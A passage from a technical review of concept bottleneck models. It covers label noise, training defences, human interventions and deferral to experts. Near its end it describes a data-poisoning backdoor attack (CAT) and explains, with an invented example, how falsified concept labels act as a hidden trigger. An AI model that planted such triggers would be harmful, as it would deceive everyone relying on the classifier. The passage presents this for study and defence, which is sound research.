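Random flips also do the most damage to rare properties. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show an orange beak. Flipping 20% of the labels removes 20 of the correct "present" labels and adds 180 false ones. Of the 260 photographs now labelled as showing an orange beak, fewer than a third actually show one. If 40% of the labels are flipped, the share falls to one in seven.

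Even so, *g* can recover many of the true labels, because the correct labels, unlike the random errors, form a pattern across many photographs. Concept accuracy therefore falls much more slowly than the noise rises. On an average photograph, *g* still gets about 4 concepts wrong after clean training, 9 after training with 20% noise and 16 with 40%. These mistakes can matter because two similar sparrows may differ in only a few concepts.

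It also matters which concepts are wrong. *f* is a weighted sum of the concept values, so an error in a heavily weighted concept can decide the result. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) supports this explanation with an experiment that moved predicted concept scores to the wrong side of 0.5 in a trained model. A classifier that picked the class whose typical list of concepts was closest to the whole predicted list performed better than a weighted sum.

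### The susceptible concepts

Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average fall across all 112. Some concepts will always do worse than average, so a susceptible group is to be expected, but the gap between the two groups is striking. About 23% of the concepts are susceptible, and at 20% noise *g* has an accuracy of 66.5% on them, against 99.0% on the rest. At 40% noise the figures are 39.6% and 98.6%, and more than nine-tenths of the wrong predictions are for susceptible concepts.

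These are also the concepts that *f* relies on. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights all belonged to the susceptible set. When Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random flips, similar concepts were susceptible, so the pattern is not due to the particular labels they corrupted.

Noise may bias *g* towards answering "absent", which is a simpler explanation than Park and colleagues' suggestion that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous in meaning. With that bias, *g* would be nearly perfect on the properties a bird lacks and poor on the ones it has. Park and colleagues illustrate the susceptible set with a single species, Le Conte's sparrow, and 23% of the 112 concepts is about 26, close to the number of properties a species has. An accuracy of 39.6% is also worse than random guessing, which fits a bias towards one answer better than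 it fits confusion.

### Repairing the answers afterwards

Park and colleagues tested how far interventions can make up for noisy training labels by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. With every concept corrected, the model trained at 20% noise reached 95.7% accuracy. Its class predictor was therefore still sound, and most of the loss in accuracy came from errors in the concepts predicted by *g*.

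At 40% noise, correcting every concept restored accuracy to only 53.1%, which is less than the clean model achieves without corrections. Users can't fix this by entering correct concept values, because *f* itself had learned the wrong associations. For Le Conte's sparrow, the ranking of the most important concepts was mostly intact at 20% noise, but at 40%, "grey back" had almost no weight and irrelevant concepts had gained influence.

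How *f* is trained also makes a large difference. In the experiments above, *f* learned from the corrupted labels. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of *g*, which contain fewer errors. At 30% noise, sequential training raised species accuracy from 23.3% to 47.0% with the same concept predictor, which had 89.1% concept accuracy. At 40% noise, the sequential model's species accuracy also collapsed, to 6.1%.

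Training *g* and *f* jointly gave the best species accuracy, 50.1% at 40% noise, but concept accuracy fell to 57.3%, well below the score for always answering "absent". The model was identifying birds from concept values that no longer matched their names. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off without added noise. In one of its models, joint training raised the species accuracy obtainable from the concept scores from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy dropped from 90% to 71%. A developer who looked only at species accuracy would choose joint training and lose much of the benefit of using concepts.

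Park and colleagues also tested deliberately wrong corrections, assigning incorrect values to randomly chosen concepts. A few of these barely reduced the performance of a model trained on clean labels, but they caused a marked further drop in a model trained on noisy labels. Careless labels therefore increase the need for human correction and make mistakes in it more harmful.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

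Park and colleagues propose one remedy for training and another for use. The first is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an existing method that changes how training searches for the model's weights. Ordinary training looks for weights *w* that make the loss ℓ(*w*), a measure of error on the training labels, as small as possible. SAM looks for weights that keep the loss small even after a slight disturbance:

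min over *w* of [ max over ‖ε‖₂ ≤ ρ of ℓ(*w* + ε) ]

Here ε is a change to the weights and ρ is the largest size allowed. The inner maximum is too expensive to find exactly, so the method takes a single step of length ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

ε̃ = ρ ∇ℓ(*w*) / ‖∇ℓ(*w*)‖₂

In each update, the program computes the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) at *w*, moves to *w* + ε̃, and computes the gradient again there. It then uses this second gradient to adjust the original *w*.

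Suppose one setting of the weights has a loss of 0.10 that rises to 0.50 when the weights change slightly, and another has a loss of 0.15 that rises only to 0.20. Ordinary training favours the first setting, whereas SAM favours the second. SAM may therefore reduce the fitting of wrong labels if fitting many isolated ones requires finely tuned weights like those in the first setting. Park and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with two linear layers, SAM acts like a penalty on large weights and large internal values, which limits how strongly wrong labels can influence training.

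On CUB, SAM raised species accuracy at every noise level. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.0% on clean labels, from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise, and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. The gain on clean labels is the largest of these three, which suggests that SAM improved the model in general rather than making it resistant to noise. Between clean labels and 20% noise, accuracy fell by 24.0 points with ordinary training and 24.8 with SAM.

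The evidence that SAM really protects against noise is better outside the main CUB experiments. On AwA2, the same increase in noise lowered the score by 4.1 points with ordinary training and by 2.0 with SAM. On CUB, the result depends on the network that processes the image, which was InceptionV3 in the main experiments. SAM reduced the drop from 20.0 points to 12.8 with ResNet-18, and from 42.6 to 30.6 with ViT-B/16. At 40% noise, none of the three networks came close to producing a usable model, and ResNet-18 with SAM scored 0.5%, the same as guessing.

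Park and colleagues also compared SAM with two older defences on CUB. Label smoothing replaces yes-or-no targets with slightly less certain ones, and symmetric cross-entropy adds a term to the loss that limits the influence of wrong labels. SAM had the highest species accuracy up to 20% noise. At 30%, symmetric cross-entropy scored 27.0% and SAM 26.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Between clean labels and 20% noise, symmetric cross-entropy lost 22.6 points and SAM lost 29.3, although symmetric cross-entropy started from a much lower score.

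### Correcting the most uncertain concepts first

The second remedy is for users to correct the susceptible concepts once the model is in use. At 20% and 30% noise, correcting the single most susceptible concept raised accuracy by around ten points, and fewer than five corrections often made the model as accurate as one trained on clean labels. But finding the susceptible concepts requires a second model trained on clean labels, and anyone who had clean labels would not need the remedy.

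Park and colleagues therefore use uncertainty as a substitute. The model ranks its concept predictions by entropy, the quantity H(*p*) from the noisy search, and the user corrects those with the highest entropy first. For a yes-or-no concept, these are the predictions closest to 0.5. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares several such rules, including this one.

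At 20% noise, the order of correction made a large difference. Correcting five concepts at random raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 56.2%, while correcting the five most uncertain raised it to 71.2%. Ten random corrections raised it to 62.1%, and correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised it to 82.0%, or 85.1% with SAM. At 40% noise, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised accuracy only from 4.0% to 10.7%, or to 12.4% with SAM, because the class predictor was already too badly damaged.

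Uncertainty tracked susceptibility only within the susceptible group; Park and colleagues found no consistent relationship among the other concepts on CUB. Their mathematical argument for the rule assumes that *f* gives all concepts about the same weight, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that a few concepts dominate. It also assumes that the model's uncertainty reflects how often it is wrong. A network that has memorised wrong labels can be confident and mistaken, and the rule would then miss the concepts that need attention.

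These corrections came from the dataset and were always right. If a photograph makes the model's prediction of a bird's wing pattern uncertain, a person may be unsure too, so corrections from real users would probably help less.

### Treating a label as a preference

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, change the loss that *g* minimises. They point out that a concept label can be wrong even when the labeller was right. Training programs routinely crop photographs at random to add variety, and a crop can cut off the tail while the label "striped tail" remains.

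The usual loss for concepts is binary cross-entropy. If the model gives probability *p* to the answer in the dataset, the loss is −log *p*, which reaches zero only when the model is certain of that answer. Penaloza and colleagues propose an alternative, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), which assumes only that the dataset's answer is better than the model's own. They adapted it from a method that trains language models on pairs of answers in which one is preferred.

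For each photograph *x*, the program draws a set of concept values *c*′ at random according to the model's current probabilities π. It then compares them with the labels *c* in the dataset:

L = −E [ log σ( log( π(*c*|*x*) / π₀(*c*|*x*) ) − log( π(*c*′|*x*) / π₀(*c*′|*x*) ) ) ]

E is the average over photographs and random draws, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. π₀ stands for prior beliefs about the concepts, and in most of the experiments "present" and "absent" have equal prior probability. With that prior and a single concept, the loss is constant when the drawn value matches the label, so the model does not change. When they differ, the loss is −log *p*, as in cross-entropy.

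CPO therefore skips some updates. It updates only when the drawn value differs from the label, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, so its average update is the cross-entropy update multiplied by 1 − *p*. Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels move CPO's update less far from its noise-free value than they move cross-entropy's. The proof relies only on 1 − *p* never being more than one. Halving every cross-entropy update would satisfy the same inequality, but it would not make the model better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

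The sizes of the updates give a more mixed picture. In the table, a low probability means that the model disagrees with the label.

| Probability the model gives to the label | Cross-entropy update | Average CPO update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

When a wrong label contradicts a confident and correct model, CPO reduces the label's effect by only a tenth. It reduces the effect much more when the model already agrees with the label. This could still help, because a network memorises a wrong label by gradually becoming certain of it, and CPO nearly stops reinforcing the label before that point, as it also does with correct labels.

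CPO also makes the model less confident. Suppose 20% of the labels on photographs of a plainly visible black beak are wrong. Under cross-entropy, the updates from correct and wrong labels balance when the model gives "black beak" a probability of 0.8. Under CPO, they balance when 0.8 × (1 − *p*)² = 0.2 × *p*², which gives a probability of two-thirds. Both models still answer correctly. Penaloza and colleagues observed that CPO gives higher uncertainty on most concepts, and they regard this as an advantage when a person has to decide what to correct.

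The experimental results are more persuasive than the theorem. With jointly trained models and no added noise, species accuracy on CUB was 75.3% with cross-entropy and 80.0% with CPO. Penaloza and colleagues then simulated labellers confusing similar properties by changing labels within a group, such as red wings to brown. With 40% of the groups altered, accuracy fell to 68.2% with cross-entropy and 78.0% with CPO. CPO therefore raised the initial accuracy and also reduced the drop caused by noise, which SAM did not do in its main CUB test.

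Part of CPO's advantage may come from an extra technique that replaces a random quarter of the predicted concepts with their labels during training. Penaloza and colleagues describe using it for CPO and for concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, but not for the plain cross-entropy model. Comparing concept embedding models trained with and without CPO avoids this difference. On clean labels, the CPO version scored 80.7% against 80.0%. With 40% of the groups altered, it scored 73.6% against 66.7%, so the benefit under noise does seem to come from the loss.

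CPO protected species accuracy better than it protected the concepts. The measure for concepts was AUC, the probability that the model scores a photograph with the property higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. At 40% group noise on CUB, the plain CPO model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.70, although its species accuracy was only two points below the clean result. As in Park and colleagues' joint models, much of the species information must have passed through the concepts in a form that a person could not read. On AwA2, CPO made almost no difference to accuracy at 30% or 40% group noise.

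### Voting within a species

The standard defence on CUB is Koh and colleagues' majority vote within each species, which cleans the labels before training. Park and colleagues flipped labels that had already been cleaned this way.

The vote is very effective against independent errors. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species. If 20% of the labels for a concept were wrong at random, a vote among 30 would be wrong about once in 4,000 cases. At 40%, it would be wrong in 10% to 18% of cases, depending on whether the property is present. A second vote on Park and colleagues' corrupted labels would therefore have undone nearly all the damage at 20% noise. Their results apply to errors that survive cleaning, and to datasets in which examples of one class do not share their concepts, such as x-rays of patients with the same grade of arthritis.

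Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels match the original worker's answer on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. The match rises to only about 84% among answers that workers marked as "definitely", so hesitant guesses explain little of the disagreement. The vote removes some errors but also overwrites some correct observations.

A jointly trained concept bottleneck model reached 72.6% species accuracy when trained on the voted labels, compared with 58.2% when trained on the workers' individual answers. The individual answers contain limited information about the species. When Saralajew and colleagues gave a classifier only these answers, without the photograph, it identified the right species just 37.5% of the time.

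However, a voted label may describe something that is not in the picture. If most photographs of a species show the legs, a bird whose legs are hidden by long grass also gets a leg colour. A female red-winged blackbird is brown and streaked, but if most of the photographs show males, her label becomes "black wings". A user who correctly changes the concept to brown would give *f* evidence for a different species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* also warns that the vote can make a model less fair, even though it improves overall performance.

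A model can learn to match voted labels without using the right part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues tested this with a network that scores each concept from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so each score can be traced to its source. After training on voted labels, the highest-scoring patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network often recognised the species from the head and inferred the other concepts. With individual labels, the figures were 59% and 46%, although those for tail and leg concepts remained below 10%.

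This changes the meaning of the 96.5% concept accuracy in Park and colleagues' clean model. A predictor that output exactly what the workers recorded for each photograph would match the voted labels only 82% of the time. To score much higher, a model has to predict the species' typical features, whether or not they are visible in the photograph.

### How random flips differ from careless people

Noise of 10% or 20% is not an extreme assumption, though the assumed pattern of errors is less realistic than the assumed rate. Penaloza and colleagues cite a study that found wrong labels on 12% of the animal photographs in the validation set of ImageNet, a widely used image collection. Those labels only name the animal, not details such as the colour of its belly.

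Careless workers concentrate errors in the photographs they label, whereas independent flips spread them evenly over the dataset. Suppose one worker in five ticks boxes at random and the rest make no mistakes. About half of the careless worker's answers are wrong, so 10% of all labels are wrong, as in Park and colleagues' mildest test. But four-fifths of the photographs have no errors, and a developer who identifies the careless workers can discard their answers. With independent flips, nearly every photograph has about 11 errors, and excluding particular workers would not lower the error rate.

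Flipping labels also produces different errors from those of a hurried worker. For a bird with 25 of the 112 properties, flipping 10% of the labels removes two or three true properties and adds about nine false ones. A hurried worker who skips boxes leaves out properties the bird has and adds few false ones.

*Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016), a survey of how researchers collect image labels, notes that people also disagree about what attributes mean. Some researchers responded by training a separate model of an attribute for each annotator. Others asked annotators which of two images shows more of an attribute. Many people find this easier than a yes-or-no judgement, but they still disagree.

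Errors that recur on every similar bird may do little harm to species accuracy. Park and colleagues had ChatGPT fill in CUB's concepts for each species and trained a model on the result. They report only 21.8% agreement with the human labels, which is hard to interpret as a label-by-label match, since tossing a coin would achieve 50%. Yet the model reached 68.5% species accuracy, a loss of 5.8 points, compared with 16.6 points when 10% of labels were flipped at random. This is probably because every photograph of a species had the same labels. *f* can learn that a certain bird has a "red" belly even if the belly is rufous, provided that the label is always the same. But if a user who knows the difference later corrects the concept, the prediction gets worse.

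Some simulations come closer to human behaviour. Park and colleagues corrupted labels within groups such as wing colour. Performance declined in a broadly similar way to when labels were flipped independently, though concept accuracy was slightly lower at 40% noise. Penaloza and colleagues used the confidence ratings from CUB's workers, flipping 10% of the labels with the highest rating and 40% of those with the lowest. Their cross-entropy model scored 73.3%, only two points below its result on clean labels.

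Real workers' answers seem to be harder to learn from than simulated noise. In Saralajew and colleagues' comparison, a jointly trained model scored 14.4 points lower with the workers' own labels than with voted labels. That experiment and the one with simulated noise used different networks, and the workers' answers include true differences between photographs as well as mistakes, so the gap does not measure carelessness alone. But it suggests that a method can pass a test with simulated noise and still struggle with labels from real workers. Random flips are an even poorer model of a malicious labeller, who could falsify only the few concepts that identify a species and leave the other labels alone.

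## Experts who correct a model while unsure or mistaken

Suppose a bird model predicts 96% of concepts correctly and the expert who checks it is right 90% of the time. If the expert reviews every concept and the program accepts every answer, the number of wrong concepts rises from 4 to 10 in 100. Ignoring the expert would keep it at 4, and accepting only some of the answers could lower it.

How much an expert's corrections reduce errors, if at all, depends on where the expert and the model each make mistakes. Suppose the model errs on 1% of 90 easy concepts and 31% of 10 hard ones, making about 4 errors in total. If an expert errs on 10% of both groups, asking the expert about only the hard concepts cuts the total to about 2. But if the expert also finds those concepts hard and gets 40% of them wrong, the total rises to about 5.

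The model's confidence can also help settle a disagreement. If the model gives "black beak" a probability of 96% and the expert answers "not black", the probability falls to about 73%, so the program should keep the model's value. If the model had given 69%, the same answer would cut the probability to 20%, and the program should accept the expert's correction. This calculation assumes that the expert and the model err independently and that the model's probabilities are accurate. An ordinary intervention discards the model's estimate in both cases. A program could also ask the expert to reconsider, as a phone app described in a later section does.

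### Entering a probability instead of yes or no

An unsure expert could enter 0.7 instead of 1, since the class predictor *f* accepts any value between 0 and 1. Collins and colleagues tested whether existing models can use such answers. They built a dataset called UMNIST. Each example shows ten handwritten digits, each a zero or a one, and the task is to count the ones. The ten concepts record whether each digit is a one.

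A setting δ controls the uncertainty. The program draws each concept value at random, between 0 and δ for a zero and between 1 − δ and 1 for a one. It also blends each digit with an image of the opposite digit in the same proportion, so the picture itself is ambiguous.

Even a little uncertainty made interventions much less effective for concept bottleneck models and concept embedding models trained on labels without uncertainty. At δ = 0.4, every value is still closer to the correct label than to the wrong one, with zeros averaging 0.2 and ones 0.8. But if *f* added up the values, an example with two ones and eight zeros would total 3.2 on average instead of 2. When δ is above 0.5, some values are also closer to the wrong label. This happens to one value in six at δ = 0.6, where the embedding models' performance dropped sharply.

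Training on uncertain labels restored much of the benefit of interventions, even when the level of uncertainty differed between training and use, but too much uncertainty in training did harm. Results were similar on CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays, where the model uses 13 findings as concepts to predict whether an x-ray is normal.

CheXpert also marks about 5% of its labels as uncertain. Entering these as 0 made interventions less effective than entering an intermediate value, because 0 also means "absent".

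Verbal answers are harder to use. CUB's workers could mark an answer as "probably", but nobody recorded what probability they meant. When Collins and colleagues tried different values, species accuracy after interventions changed, at times dramatically. The results also depended on which options the doubt applied to. A worker may be certain that a beak is not rounded but undecided between "dagger" and "pointed". Spreading that doubt over every beak shape made interventions considerably less useful.

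Interventions worked best when they used the average answer for the whole species instead of one worker's answer about one photograph. But a user could supply that average only if they already knew the species, so this result is a poor guide to how well a real correction would work.

### How well people judge their own certainty

To collect actual probabilities, Collins and colleagues recruited 89 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person judged two CUB photographs on all 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour. For each group, they ticked the options they found plausible and dragged a bar to set a probability for each. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, contains 4,984 judgements. Several trained models had all misclassified about half of the photographs, so CUB-S is harder than CUB as a whole.

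Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and finds the gap between each group's average stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right. It then averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose someone gives 50 answers with 70% confidence, of which 30 are right, and 50 with 100% confidence, of which 45 are right. Both gaps are 10 percentage points, so the calibration error is too.

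Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. The scores make participants look better calibrated than they were, because many options are easy to rule out. If a participant correctly gives 0% to 13 of the 15 belly colours and is 30 points off on the other two, the average gap is only 4 points. The scores compare participants' answers with the average of the original CUB answers for each species, which, like the majority vote, does not capture differences between individual birds.

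On average, participants put small probabilities too low and large ones too high. Collins and colleagues suggest that people saved effort by ticking only a few options, which left the rest at 0%, and by rounding high probabilities up to 100%. The most common values were 0 and 100, with another peak at 50, the interface's default. A program with a record of a person's earlier answers could partly correct such regular errors. For example, if that person's "100%" answers were right nine times in ten, it could enter 0.9 instead.

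Some mistakes came from vocabulary or the photograph. Participants rarely chose "buff", a pale yellowish brown, even when it fitted. People who saw the same photograph often disagreed about wing shape and wing pattern. Participants also gave substantial probability to attributes outside the usual set of 112, which a user of a standard model could not enter.

### Answers that turned correct predictions wrong

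Collins and colleagues then used the CUB-S answers as interventions. In one test, they ordered the concepts using a rule called Skyline, which uses the true species and the person's answers in advance. At each step it picks the answer that most increases the probability of the true species. No real system would have this information, but the test gives a rough upper limit on what a good choice of questions could achieve.

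Even with Skyline, accuracy rose quickly at first and then fell as the last answers were added. Some answers corrected a wrong prediction, while others made a correct prediction wrong. Skyline tended to leave certain answers until last, including those about the colour of the upperparts. Training on uncertain labels derived from CUB's confidence marks reduced the damage but did not remove it. Plain concept bottleneck models did worse than embedding models.

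An answer in this test could do harm without being wrong. A sensible answer of 0.6 may have been unlike the values *f* was trained on. The experiment does not separate harm caused by wrong answers from harm caused by unfamiliar values. Park and colleagues' test did, using deliberately wrong interventions, which did the most harm to models trained on noisy labels.

A program can try to avoid unhelpful questions. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) give each concept a score and ask about the one with the highest:

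score = α × uncertainty + β × importance − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the prediction's entropy, as in Park and colleagues' rule. Importance is how much the answer is expected to change the probability of the currently predicted class. With five questions, the method gained 5–10% in accuracy over competing methods on CUB, CheXpert and a set of knee x-rays.

Every answer in those tests was the true value, and the score has no term for the chance that a person is wrong. On CheXpert, anyone can spot some concepts, such as a pacemaker or other support device, while others require a radiologist. If the model is most uncertain about the concepts that require a radiologist, the program will put the hardest questions to whoever is available.

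### Learning when to defer

Learning to defer is a family of training methods that take the expert's accuracy into account. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) apply it to concept bottleneck models in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*. Each concept predictor can output "present", "absent" or "defer". If it defers, the program asks the expert and passes the answer to *f*. The species predictor can defer in the same way.

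Training aims to minimise a simple count. When the model answers by itself, a wrong answer costs 1. When it defers, the cost is λ for the expert's time, plus 1 if the expert is wrong. Deferring therefore pays when

P(expert right) > P(model right) + λ

Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and λ is 0.05. The model should defer to the expert on a concept it gets right 69% of the time, but not on one it gets right 88% of the time.

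The count changes in jumps, so ordinary training methods cannot minimise it directly. Pugnana and colleagues use a smooth substitute:

L = Σ [ Ψ(truth) + (1 − λ) · 1[expert right] · Ψ(defer) + λ · 1[expert wrong] · Σₖ Ψ(*k*) ]

The outer sum covers every concept and the species. In the simplest version, Ψ(*a*) is −log of the probability the model gives output *a*. Each bracketed condition equals 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise, and *k* runs over all outputs except "defer". The first term favours the true answer. The second favours deferring on examples the expert got right, and the third discourages deferring on examples the expert got wrong.

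Suppose λ = 0 and, in a group of similar photographs, the beak is black in 69% and the expert labels 90% correctly. The loss is smallest when the probabilities of "present", "absent" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.69 to 0.31 to 0.90, or 36%, 16% and 47%. "Defer" is the largest, so the program asks the expert. If 96% of the beaks were black, the probabilities would be 51%, 2% and 47%, and the model would answer by itself. For λ above zero, the same calculation gives the inequality above.

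Pugnana and colleagues prove that the substitute has the right minimum if the predictors train separately and share no adjustable weights. They meet this condition by training the image-processing network first and then freezing it.

The simulated experts were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time on an artificial dataset of 1,000 examples. The table shows results with the expert who was always right.

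| Cost of asking (λ) | Concepts left to the expert | Final answers left to the expert | Concept accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 76% | 35% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| 0.20 | 52% | 5% | 97.5% | 88.6% |
| 0.30 | 20% | 1% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 83.9% | 83.0% |

Much of the gain comes from asking the expert for the final answer. Between λ = 0.10 and λ = 0.20, concept accuracy falls by 2 points, but final accuracy falls by more than 9 because the expert gives fewer final answers. A version that could defer only on concepts reached about 91% final accuracy even when the perfect expert supplied every concept. By the inequality, an expert who is right 60% of the time should rarely be worth asking, because the model already gets 84% of the concepts right.

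A test on 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles used real people's answers for the final class and simulated perfect answers for the concepts. The concepts could not distinguish some classes, such as deer and cats. With no penalty for asking, accuracy was 98.4%, and the model still gave 82% of the final answers itself. With the penalty λ set to 0.5, accuracy fell to 82.9%.

On CUB, Pugnana and colleagues used the workers' confidence marks to simulate an expert who could get concepts wrong but always named the species correctly. When the penalty for deferring was low, accuracy was close to 100% because the system left nearly every species to the expert. At higher penalties, deferring on concepts brought no visible benefit. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and a version that could defer only on the species did equally well. This agrees with the arithmetic at the start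 of the section, since a fallible expert can add little when the model is already right about most concepts.

Predictions for individual photographs can still improve. For one sparrow partly hidden by grass, the model deferred on five of the 112 concepts, and the simulated answers corrected the predicted species.

The method must first be trained on data that includes both the true values and the expert's own answers to the same questions. With 100 answers about a concept, an estimated accuracy of 90% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, and collecting that many for each of 112 concepts would take 11,200 answers. CUB does not record who gave which answer, so a system trained on it can model only the average worker.

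What the system learns about an expert may also stop being true. A new expert may have different weaknesses, and a malicious one could behave well only during training, as one could on test questions. The system decides whether to defer before it sees the expert's answer, and if it defers, it accepts even an implausible answer.

### Reusing past corrections

CB2M, Steinmann and colleagues' method for reusing interventions, saves each correction with an encoding of the photograph, the list of numbers that enters the last layer of the concept predictor *g*. It then compares each new photograph's encoding with every stored one. If the nearest is within a set distance, CB2M applies the correction saved with it before running *f*. Otherwise the model predicts as usual.

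A wider threshold reuses more corrections but risks applying them to the wrong birds. Steinmann and colleagues use simulated corrections taken from the true labels to look for the widest threshold at which reuse does not lower accuracy.

In a test on CUB, the program stored corrections for one set of photographs and then classified copies altered with changed colours, blur, blacked-out areas or speckles. Species accuracy rose from 64.8% to 69.1%. On the photographs that received a stored correction, probably about one in twenty, it rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. The test favours the method because the program may already have stored the original of each altered copy with the right answer. Retraining the model on the same corrections raised overall accuracy further, to 74.7%.

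In a harder test, a model trained on handwritten digits had to decide whether the digits in photographs of house numbers were odd or even. Stored corrections raised its accuracy from 51.0%, about the same as guessing, to 57.3%.

The memory can also help decide where to ask for help, because photographs close to known mistakes are likely to produce new ones. On ordinary CUB photographs, this detected mistakes about as well as checking the model's confidence. It did better than confidence when each training photograph had a coloured patch that identified the species and the test photographs did not. There, it ranked a wrong prediction as more suspicious than a right one 85% of the time, against 77% for the model's confidence.

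All the experiments assumed correct feedback, so they do not measure the effect of a wrong correction, but the procedure makes that effect fairly predictable. Suppose a hasty user removes "black beak" from a photograph of a black-beaked bird, and that entry is the nearest match within the threshold for 20 later photographs. All 20 get the wrong value. Correct entries slightly further away have no effect, because the program uses only the nearest one. Steinmann and colleagues suggest that combining several neighbours could make the method more robust.

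A user may also "correct" a prediction that was right. In the experiments, the memory held only photographs that the model had misclassified, and the experimenters could check its predictions against the true species. In ordinary use, a mistaken correction in the memory could override correct predictions on similar birds.

A wrong correction is easier to remove if it is stored as a separate entry than if the model has been retrained on it. When someone notices a bad prediction, the program can trace it to the single entry that supplied the correction, and deleting that entry stops its effect on every similar photograph. Retraining on a wrong correction changes many of the model's weights, so removing its influence may require training again. A person still has to recognise the bad stored entry, and needs the original photograph to do so because people can't interpret the encoding alone.

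### When a correct answer makes the prediction worse

CB2M also relies on correct concept values improving the final prediction, but they do not always do so. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) provides artificial tasks in which the true concepts and the rule connecting them to the answer are known. In one task, the model checks whether completed Sudoku boards, shown as images, are valid. Its 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and all 27 must be true for a board to be valid.

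Suppose someone has swapped two digits in the same column and block, which breaks two rows. The model misses both faults but wrongly reports one in another column, so its verdict of "invalid" is correct by luck. If a user correctly marks that column as valid, the verdict changes to "valid", which is wrong. The verdict becomes right again only when the user also marks one of the broken rows as invalid.

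Corrections can also do harm when the list of concepts is incomplete. Many newer models pass *f* some extra, unnamed values that carry information missing from the concepts. In an invented example, *f* adds a concept value to one extra value, and the total should be 1. In dim photographs, *g* gives the concept 0.6 instead of its true value of 1, and the extra value of 0.4 brings the total to 1. When a user correctly changes the concept to 1, the extra value stays at 0.4 and the total becomes 1.4. If *f* associates 1.4 with a different species, the correction causes a mistake.

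In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) define the harm from correcting a set of concepts *S* as

η(*S*) = R(*S*) − R(∅)

R(*S*) is the average loss after a user correctly sets every concept in *S*, and R(∅) is the average loss with no corrections. If R(*S*) − R(∅) is positive, correct answers made the predictions worse on average. The harm is partial if the user has corrected only some of the concepts, as is usual when a model has more than a hundred.

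Verghese and colleagues prove that such harm can be arbitrarily large even in models that nearly satisfy two conditions previously proposed as safeguards. These conditions are that the extra values hold all the useful information missing from the concepts, and that information about a concept stays in that concept's own value. The proof constructs an example, so it does not show how often large harm occurs.

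Their experiments suggest that harm is common but usually small. For CUB, they made 80 lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. Training the model to perform well after a full set of corrections removed this harm, but in 91% of the orders there was still at least one stage where the model did worse than with no corrections. The worst stage raised the loss by 0.0054 on average. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, that reduces the probability of the correct species by about 0.5% in relative terms. The harm on individual photographs can be larger than this average.

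An additional training penalty made corrections less harmful. During training, the program corrects a random set of concepts, then one more, and adds a penalty if the last correction raises the loss. This adjusts *f* and the extra values but not the concept predictions. The share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51%, and the average worst harm fell to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

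Harm was greater when the concept list left out more of the information needed to identify the species. Similarly, when Collins and colleagues left half of the concepts out of training on UMNIST, interventions lowered the accuracy of plain concept bottleneck models, and uncertain answers lowered it further.

A fall in accuracy after a correction is therefore weak evidence against the person who made the correction. A developer who rated users by whether their corrections improved predictions would give a low rating to the person who correctly said the Sudoku column had no fault. The developer would give a high rating to someone who reported a non-existent fault on an invalid board that the model had judged valid.

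Comparing people's answers with the true concept values would be fairer, but those values are often uncertain. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models used CUB, and they list noisy, missing and subjective labels among its flaws. In their artificial tasks, a researcher can add errors to the answers or hide a concept, while keeping everything else the same, to find out whether the person or the model caused the damage.

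## Malicious concept labels and a voting defence

A malicious labeller can choose which labels to falsify, so a few wrong ones can serve a particular purpose, such as planting a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in concept bottleneck models by using a combination of concept values as the trigger. Their attack, CAT, and a refined version, CAT+, differ in how the attacker picks the trigger concepts.

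### How the backdoor works

The attacker has full access to the training data but can alter the labels of only a limited share of the photographs. The attacker sets the trigger concepts to fixed values and replaces the species name with a target species, leaving the photographs unchanged.

In an invented example, the trigger is "olive eyes" together with "forked tail", and the target is the pelican. The attacker takes photographs of crows, gulls and sparrows, marks each bird as having both properties, and relabels it "pelican". The class predictor *f* learns to predict "pelican" from this combination, whatever the other concepts are. Few real birds have both properties, so the model still names most birds correctly.

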